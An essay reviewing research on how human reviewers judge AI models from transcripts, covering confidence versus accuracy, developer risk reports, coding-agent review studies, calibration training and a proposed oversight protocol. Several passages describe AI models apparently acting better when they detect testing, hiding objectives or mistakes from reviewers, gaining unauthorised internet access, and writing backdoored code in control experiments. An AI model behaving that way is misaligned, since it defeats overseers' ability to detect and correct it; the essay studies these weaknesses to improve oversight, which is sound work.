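A company bases its decision to release a model on more than one person's conversation with it, but people's impressions affect the decision at several points. During training, people rate the model's answers, and the ratings influence how it behaves. Before release, testers talk with it and read transcripts of test scenarios. When it works as an agent, somebody has to check its work. Staff who use it every day form opinions about how far they can trust it.

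Developers cite this sort of experience as evidence of safety. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice. Among its reasons are its alignment assessment of current models and its experience with earlier ones. That experience presumably includes much ordinary use by staff, who would notice blatant misbehaviour but could easily miss something rare or hidden. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes as one limitation of its case.

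Staff opinion has sometimes carried even more weight. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its judgment of what the models could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model for similar work, and talk to each other about it, provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

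A long period of use without an obvious problem is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in its August report that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not misalignment, but it shows that a fault can last for months when nothing draws attention to it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

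### How far this evidence can rule out misalignment

Although Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, they called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

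They had agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so their agreement will become less reassuring as the models improve. The review was fairly lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in the company's tests, though METR too relied partly on experience with earlier models. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, because the model might have behaved better when it noticed that it was being tested. Reading more transcripts from such tests would not solve this problem.

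In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the difficulty goes beyond one company and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Too much then depends on the private judgment of people who have seen the evidence, and their confidence is hard for anyone else to check.

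### Why longer review could let more errors through

It may seem that reviewers should simply read more. The psychological research suggests an argument against this, which has three premises:

1. Reading more makes reviewers more confident.
2. Beyond some point, it does not make them more accurate.
3. Reviewers use their confidence to decide when to stop reading, what to approve and what to escalate, meaning pass to someone else for a closer look.

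If all three are true, longer review can let more errors through.

Suppose reviewers have provisionally approved 1,000 transcripts but missed an error in 50 of them. They escalate the transcripts they feel least sure about to a second check, which catches every error in the transcripts it covers, but their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right.

| Share escalated | Errors caught | Errors left |
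|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 10%, because reviewers feel surer | 5 | 45 |

Ten more errors get through because the reviewers ask for help less often, not because they make new mistakes. The company does 200 fewer second checks, and whether that justifies the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does.

Longer reading could still be worthwhile if it led reviewers to correct enough of their own mistakes. To do as well as before, they would have to reduce the errors among the 1,000 transcripts from 50 to about 39, because escalating 10% of those errors would leave 35. With a smaller improvement, the whole process would be less safe than before, even though each reviewer would be more accurate.

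The argument also holds if reviewers' confidence is informative. Suppose the 100 transcripts they feel least sure about contain 20 of the errors, and the next 200 contain 15. Escalating 30% of transcripts leaves 15 errors, while escalating 10% leaves 30. These reviewers let fewer errors through than the ones in the table, but the drop in escalation increases their missed errors by more, because they stop escalating transcripts they were right to doubt.

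### Checking the work of a coding agent

The best recent evidence on how people review an agent's work comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew some Python. In each of six short tasks, an AI agent wrote the code and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

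The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a mistake that made an automatic test fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke one of the requirements but still passed the test. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 on a five-point scale, whether people had fixed the defect or missed it. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%).

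In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than rely on the test, for example by running the code themselves or asking the agent about it. The table shows how far the checking went.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked for a problem related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
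| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two of the 28 defects by a different route.)

One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Someone could rerun the example in the instructions, or test a cancelled charge, and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund was more useful than any number of tests without a refund, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't.

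In 23 cases, people did only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without naming anything to look for. In five others, they produced the evidence that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. An overseer could make either mistake with a transcript, by reading every page without a particular question in mind or by seeing the crucial line and not recognising its importance.

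Visible activity was a poor guide to whether people were evaluating the code. Typing speed and mouse movements did not distinguish those who fixed a defect from those who missed it. People who fixed one spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. In the interviews, one person said even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

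People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, since someone who generally rated herself highly did not necessarily check more.

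Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The tasks were short and had planted defects, and some participants said the stakes felt low. Professionals reviewing code for a bank might check more carefully, but they would also have far more code to read. Results varied widely between tasks, so another set of defects could have produced a very different average.

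### Testing the premises

Much of the evidence that reading more raises confidence comes from other tasks, such as judging Joseph Kidd or predicting football games. Dissanayake and colleagues offer only weak support. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but they were only 0.2 to 0.3 points more confident after the longer tasks. Their confidence was already close to the top of the scale, so it may have had little room to rise. If so, the danger was that people felt sure too early, and spending more time added little to that danger.

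Reading more can also lower confidence. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they saw the withheld examples. Those examples helped them judge the monitoring, whereas another batch of routine transcripts might only have reassured them. The first premise, that reading more raises confidence, is therefore most plausible when the new material resembles what a reviewer has already seen.

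The same study seems to count against the second premise, that extra reading stops improving accuracy, because time spent on a task was strongly associated with fixing the defect. But people spent part of the extra time correcting and retesting code after they had found the problem, so we can't tell from the figures whether a participant who stopped after six minutes would have found the defect by working for eleven.

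In the second round of tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks (91%, compared with 92% in the first round), but their checks were more likely to expose the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Better questions seem to have mattered more than a greater willingness to check. Participants had both seen their first-round results and had practice, so the study can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. Their average confidence went from 4.17 to 4.09, so learning about their mistakes did not make them noticeably less sure of themselves.

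Other studies give more reason to expect accuracy to level off. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did no better after 20 minutes of research than if they had copied the model's answers, and Rathi and colleagues' student readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. Nobody has established how much people need to read to judge a model's alignment, and the amount surely depends on the fault they are looking for.

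Confidence clearly influences how people review, as the third premise requires, but other things do too. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described becoming "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when they had just seen a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That could mean one success was enough to restore their trust.

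But the second group had only six people, and overall, silent defects that came after a visible failure were fixed about as often as those that came before (40% and 39%). Participants also said they checked less because of time pressure and low stakes. In those cases, people may stop reading even though they know they could be wrong.

A company's rules can also affect whether higher confidence leads to fewer second checks. If the company always sends the least confident 30% of verdicts for a second check, a general rise in confidence will not change how many it sends. The rise could reduce that number if reviewers escalate only when their confidence falls below some level, or if they decide for themselves when to ask for help.

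No study has measured all three steps in the same reviewers, so the argument remains a prediction. It is most convincing for a reviewer who keeps reading similar material, gets no feedback and decides alone whether anyone else should look at it.

### Looking for a definite violation

The main objection is that many reviewers are looking for a particular event, such as an agent deleting a file without permission, rather than forming an impression. Any page they haven't read might contain that event, so reading more improves their accuracy until they have finished the transcript.

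Suppose 5% of transcripts contain one violation, which is equally likely to be on any page, and a reviewer recognises 80% of the violations she reads. If she reads half a transcript and finds nothing, the chance that it contains a violation falls to 3.1%, by Bayes' rule. If she finishes it and still finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.0%, so her confidence that it contains no violation should rise as she reads.

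A reviewer's confidence should rise only as far as her ability to recognise a violation allows. If she recognises 39% of violations, the rate at which people fixed silent defects in the coding experiment, the chance of a violation is still 3.1% after she has read everything and found none. If she wrongly believed that she recognised 80%, she would put that chance at 1.0% and be overconfident, even though every page she read had helped.

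An overseer may also be reading the wrong transcripts. Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the company discovered while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which more careful reading of the original 141,000 would not have revealed.

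The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work. A search of this size therefore needs automated review, and people can read only a small selection of the transcripts.

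Many oversight tasks require both a search and an overall judgment, but the balance varies.

| Task | What the reviewer has to decide | Mostly a search or an impression? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an agent's actions for unauthorised access | Did it enter a system without permission? | Search |
| Checking code against a written requirement | Does it subtract refunds? | Search |
| Rating answers for training | Which answer is better? | Impression, unless one contains a clear error |
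| Estimating from daily use what a model can do | Could it replace a researcher? | Impression |
| Assessing a model before release | Is it honest across situations? | Impression, supported by searches |

Reviewers can shift from looking for specific errors to forming a general impression without noticing. A reviewer who asks whether the code subtracts refunds knows what would prove it wrong. If she asks only whether the code looks fine, she has no such test, and she may feel surer with every sensible line she reads. The 23 cases of purely general checking in the coding experiment were probably closer to asking whether the code looked fine.

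Searches can also lead reviewers to an overall judgment that the results don't justify. A reviewer who is sure that 500 transcripts contain no unauthorised access still knows much less about situations that none of them covers. The objection therefore holds for many checks of an agent's past actions, but gives much less support to a verdict on a model's disposition.

### When people and AI judges read the same transcripts

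A violation that seems clear on paper may be harder to identify in a conversation. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models in 904 scenarios designed to pressure their alignment. In one, a user claims experience with a startup accelerator to get a model to withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan. The model passes if it maintains the criticism and fails if it defers to the claimed authority. In some scenarios, the tester sends a further message only if the model has already begun to give way, so the conversation gets longer only when the extra length is likely to be informative.

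Claude Opus 4.5 scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 and noted which good and bad behaviours it saw. Fifty people then judged 50 of the transcripts in the same way, with five people reading each one. The last two rows of the table use the F1 score, which is 1 if two judges choose exactly the same behaviours and 0 if their choices have nothing in common.

| Comparison between the AI judge and people | Agreement |
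|---|---|
| Correlation between overall scores | 0.84 |
| Scores within one point of each other | 84% |
| Same verdict of pass, borderline or fail | 70% |
| Which good behaviours were present (F1) | 0.69 |
| Which bad behaviours were present (F1) | 0.11 |

The AI judge and the people largely agreed about how well a model had behaved, but hardly at all about what it had done wrong. Both could give a transcript 2 out of 5 for different faults. A developer who fixed only the fault one of them named might leave the other in place.

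Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous definitions, differences in interpretation or the design of the rating form may explain the disagreement. The small number of cases may also contribute, since only eight of the selected transcripts were clear failures by the AI judge's scores. People agreed closely about how badly the failed transcripts had gone and disagreed most about borderline ones. So a clear failure may be easy to recognise, even if readers describe it differently.

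The strong correlation between overall scores does not show that either the people or the AI judge was right, because both could give a high score to the same polite but misleading answer. Petrova and Burden also chose transcripts from across the range, including 12 clear passes and 30 borderline cases. In everyday monitoring, where nearly every transcript may be harmless, a judge could agree with people about almost all of them and still miss a harmful one.

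Using AI judges may not remove the effects of length either. Petrova and Burden cite earlier research in which AI judges preferred longer answers and favoured models from their own family, although they found negligible favouritism when Claude judged Claude. People who oversee an AI judge also have to decide how far to trust it. If they read only the transcripts it flags, they can find its false alarms but not the problems it missed, so they may grow more confident in it without learning how many there are.

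## Which changes to the review procedure help?

An overseer's employer can improve her judgments without giving her more to read. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) divides remedies for biased judgment into those that change the thinker, such as training, and those that change the environment, such as redesigning a procedure. Researchers have tested several remedies, but mostly on judgments about quiz questions, court cases and job applicants rather than chatbots.

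### Writing down reasons against the verdict

An overseer who has decided that a model is honest can easily think of evidence that it is. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether people become better calibrated when they also have to look for evidence against their conclusion.

Participants answered two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, which took about three minutes per question. The table shows the results for 68 people.

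| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.9% | 72.0% | 9.1 points | 0.246 |
| Reasons first | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.8 points | 0.209 |

In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote just one or two reasons. Writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, though overconfidence fell only from 7.4 points to 5.2. Writing a supporting reason made no difference. Writing one of each had no significant effect, perhaps because people chose weak objections that merely qualified the supporting reason. An overseer who writes that a model is honest but sometimes a little vague is raising a similarly weak objection.

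People also had trouble coming up with objections. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it. When people in the first experiment decided how sure they were of each answer, they paid little attention to the objections they had written. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen option, but at about zero with the strength of the first reason against it.

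The method failed in a large test outside the laboratory. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a coming case and the probability of achieving it. The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to give reasons they might fail before stating the probability. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without this step, and calibration was no better. The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases.

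Lawyers probably already know the weak points of a case, and they have a stake in winning. An overseer whose company is waiting to release a model may be more like these lawyers than like a student answering a quiz. Eighteen of the 212 lawyers gave no reasons.

Asking people to think about more possibilities can backfire. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggest that spelling out how likely each outcome is may reinforce what people already believed. If the overseer is given arguments for both answers, as Recchia and colleagues did, she at least doesn't have to come up with the objections herself.

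### Predictions that somebody can mark

After their cases ended, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues compared the outcomes with the goals the lawyers had originally stated and found that only 57% had achieved them. People who don't write down a prediction can later persuade themselves they were right.

An overseer can test her feeling that she knows a model by predicting what it will do in situations she has not seen. Suppose a colleague prepares 20 tasks in which the model is likely to make a mistake that the user won't notice. For each one, the overseer writes down the probability that the model will report the mistake. The colleague then runs the tasks and calculates her Brier score.

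Her score should be compared with that of someone who knows only that similar models report about 70% of such mistakes and gives that probability every time. If the model reports 14 of the 20 mistakes, that person would score 0.21. If the overseer gives 80% to the outcome she expects on each task and is right 15 times, she scores 0.19. After hours with this model, she does better by 0.02, which could easily be luck over 20 tasks. Without the comparison, she might take credit for predictions that would suit almost any chatbot, as Swann and Gill's participants could have done with their roommates.

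In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 participants GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and scored their predictions of its answer to a related one. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the related one whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted first without the model's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

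| | Confidence (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 3.21 | 61.4% |
| With the explanation | 4.38 | 63.4% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's explanations can raise people's confidence in their predictions about it much more than the accuracy of those predictions. The accuracy gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the questions again.

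The choice of related question made a much bigger difference. When the related question changed only one word, such as "all" to "some", people were right more than 80% of the time, often by assuming that the model would repeat its answer. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than guessing. A test of only small variations would have suggested that these people understood the model well.

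The predictions should therefore include unfamiliar kinds of task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people's expectations about one question changed after they saw a model answer another. Their example is a model that can do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus, which few people would expect. From these data, they estimated that short interactions would make people overconfident about the largest models when mistakes had serious consequences.

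Newer models may be easier to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), more capable models behaved more coherently across settings, so predicting each one accurately took less information about it. But the predictions came from statistical models rather than people, and they were about probability estimates and decisions, not honesty under pressure.

Researchers can also score forecasts of misalignment itself. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces more than 5,000 questions about whether training a model on particular data will cause a particular failure, and finds that leading AI models are not naturally good at answering them. The AI forecasters worked from training data instead of conversations, so the results don't show how well an overseer would do.

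Replacing human overseers with AI systems in such tests would be cheaper, but the results might not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones.

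### What calibration training teaches

Marking an overseer's predictions gives her feedback she seldom gets otherwise. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came immediately after the first session. On questions about as hard as those in *Reasons for Confidence*, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0.

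In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among business students forecasting American football games.

However, the benefit does not reliably carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) trained 25 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates with general-knowledge questions. The ranges they were 80% confident in contained the right answer 42% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. On petroleum engineering questions, the figure was 50%, about the same as for people without the training.

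Training may also make people less confident without helping them recognise when they are right. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian analysts. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when estimating ranges, which they made too narrow, and underconfident on true-or-false questions. The course improved their ranges but made them more underconfident on true-or-false questions. Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

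The study had no comparison group, but improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other, which also suggests that the analysts had not learned a general skill. An overseer should therefore practise on the kinds of judgments she will make in her work. A course that uses questions about city populations might teach her to lower every probability by ten points, including those that were already too low.

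Her employer should also keep a separate record for each reviewer. According to *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a study of 942 Americans, people who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on others, even when performance was apparently random. A rating of 90% confidence from one reviewer may therefore mean the same as 75% from another.

Teaching people about biases in general has a small effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

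### Fixed questions and a scoring rule

In an unstructured conversation, the overseer can decide afterwards which answers mattered. She has less freedom to do so if somebody beforehand writes the questions, defines good and bad answers, and sets a rule for combining the scores.

Since Meehl's 1954 review, researchers have compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. According to *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000), people occasionally match the formulas in these comparisons but typically do worse. Also in 2000, William Grove and his collaborators published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People did about as well as the formulas in many of the comparisons and substantially better in only a few.

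A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, unlike Slovic's handicappers. It also uses only the facts its designers included, so a charming but irrelevant detail they left out can't dilute better evidence.

Employers use a similar method in structured interviews, asking every candidate the same questions and scoring each answer on a fixed scale. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his collaborators estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlated at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

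For a chatbot, the questions might include whether it reported a mistake without prompting, and whether it kept a correct position when the user claimed authority but gave no argument. Reviewers could score each from 0 to 2 as soon as they had the evidence, and someone else could add up the scores. A serious violation, such as one attempt to deceive a user about a dangerous action, should override the total, just as the broken leg overrides the statistical prediction in Meehl's example.

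Choosing which questions to include is harder. Employers can check which interview answers predicted good work, but nobody has a large collection of ordinary models whose dispositions are known, so weighting the questions equally is a guess. If developers know the questions, they may train models to score well on them without improving their behavior elsewhere. Reviewers also need precise definitions, since Petrova and Burden found that people and an AI judge could agree on a score while naming different faults.

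Making reviewers answerable for their verdicts does not solve these problems. Ruscio told half of his 112 student participants that they would have to justify their predictions in front of their peers. This made their confidence more appropriate in some conditions but did not change their accuracy.

### Fresh conversations with independent reviewers

A company with three hours of reviewers' time may do better to have three people each talk to the chatbot for an hour than to have one person talk to it for three. In the earlier illustration of redundancy, all the messages in a conversation shared half of the variation, so adding messages could not remove that half. It can partly average out if different people hold separate conversations.

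How much error averages out across reviewers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier illustration and compares one person reading 48 messages with three people splitting the same number.

| Variation common to all reviewers | One reviewer, 48 messages | Three reviewers, 16 messages each | Unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 88% | 100% |
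| One-tenth of the total | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| Half of the total | 76% | 76% | 76% |

In the middle row, the variance of the three reviewers' average score is 0.1 + 0.4/3 + 0.5/48, or about 0.24. The first term is the error all reviewers share, so adding reviewers doesn't reduce it. In the bottom row, all reviewers react to each model the same way, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Reviewers are likely to share some errors. Most people may think a model is honest because it writes modestly about its limits, and a model that hides an objective from one reviewer can hide it from the others. Reviewers given the same instructions may also ask similar questions. The company can reduce this overlap by assigning reviewers different tasks and choosing people with different backgrounds, including some who expect to find problems.

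Reviewers also need to record their scores before they talk to each other. Otherwise the first confident person may influence the rest, and three similar verdicts will look like stronger evidence than they are. Shorter conversations miss faults that appear only after hours of use, so at least one reviewer should examine long conversations if people will use the model that way.

### Transcripts with known faults

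Reviewers can agree with each other and still all miss the same faults. To measure how much they miss, a company can mix transcripts with known faults into the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

AI researchers already plant faults in experiments, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with code and Sheshadri and colleagues did with hidden behaviours. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and his collaborators had GPT-4 write code with backdoors to measure how well different oversight procedures stopped them. Published examples of companies routinely testing their human reviewers this way are hard to find.

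A company can use the results to estimate how many real faults a reviewer missed. Suppose she catches 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75%, and also finds six real ones. If the real faults are equally hard to spot, the queue probably contained about 6 / 0.75 = 8, so she missed about two. Considering only the uncertainty about her catch rate, the total could be between about seven and ten. If she had caught three of only four planted faults, the estimate would still be eight, but the total could be anywhere from six to about 31.

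The company should also count false alarms on transcripts that others have checked thoroughly, because someone who flagged everything would catch every planted fault.

The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted faults is that a company can plant only faults it has thought of. If real faults are subtler, reviewers will miss a larger share of them than of the planted ones. Reviewers may also search harder when they know that a third of the transcripts contain a fault than they would if only one in 10,000 did. Still, telling reviewers the answers after the test gives them labelled examples, which helped Fischhoff and Slovic's participants learn to recognise malignant ulcers.

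### A protocol for three hours

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model reports its mistakes to users when it works as an agent. The plan below uses 180 minutes of staff time, divided mainly among three reviewers. Other staff prepare the planted faults and test tasks beforehand, and can reuse much of that work for later models.

| Step | Total minutes | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
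| One person fixes the questions, the scoring rule and the results that will trigger a further check | 15 | None for the whole step; the support comes from hiring and clinical prediction |
| Each reviewer holds three five-minute conversations on different tasks and scores each one | 45 | Indirect: more varied material helped an AI investigator find hidden behaviours |
| Each reviewer reads ten short excerpts, four of them with planted faults, then sees the answers | 45 | Planted faults have measured detection in code and models; the benefit of feedback is less certain |
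| Each reviewer gives probabilities for the model's behaviour in ten unseen tasks | 30 | Hong and Roth scored people's predictions, but did not test whether marking them improves later judgments |
| Each reviewer writes the strongest reasons against her verdict, then states her confidence | 30 | None; the support comes from quiz questions, and the test with lawyers found no benefit |
| One person combines the scores, marks the predictions and applies the rule for further checks | 15 | None for the whole step; the support comes from clinical prediction |

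Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the division of time is based on judgment. If the company had to drop something, the reasons against the verdict would be a sensible choice, because the evidence that they help is mixed.

Suppose all three reviewers find the model candid in conversation. They catch eight of the 12 planted faults and predict a 5% chance that the model will hide its mistake in each of the 30 unseen tasks. Earlier models hid their mistakes in 20% of such tasks. When the company runs the tasks, the new model hides its mistake in six of them, also 20%.

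The reviewers' Brier score is 0.18, worse than the 0.16 that someone who had never talked with the model would have scored by saying 20% every time. The company should therefore give little weight to their shared impression that the model is candid, and order a further check. It has also learned that the model hid six mistakes out of 30, which is worth knowing even without the predictions.
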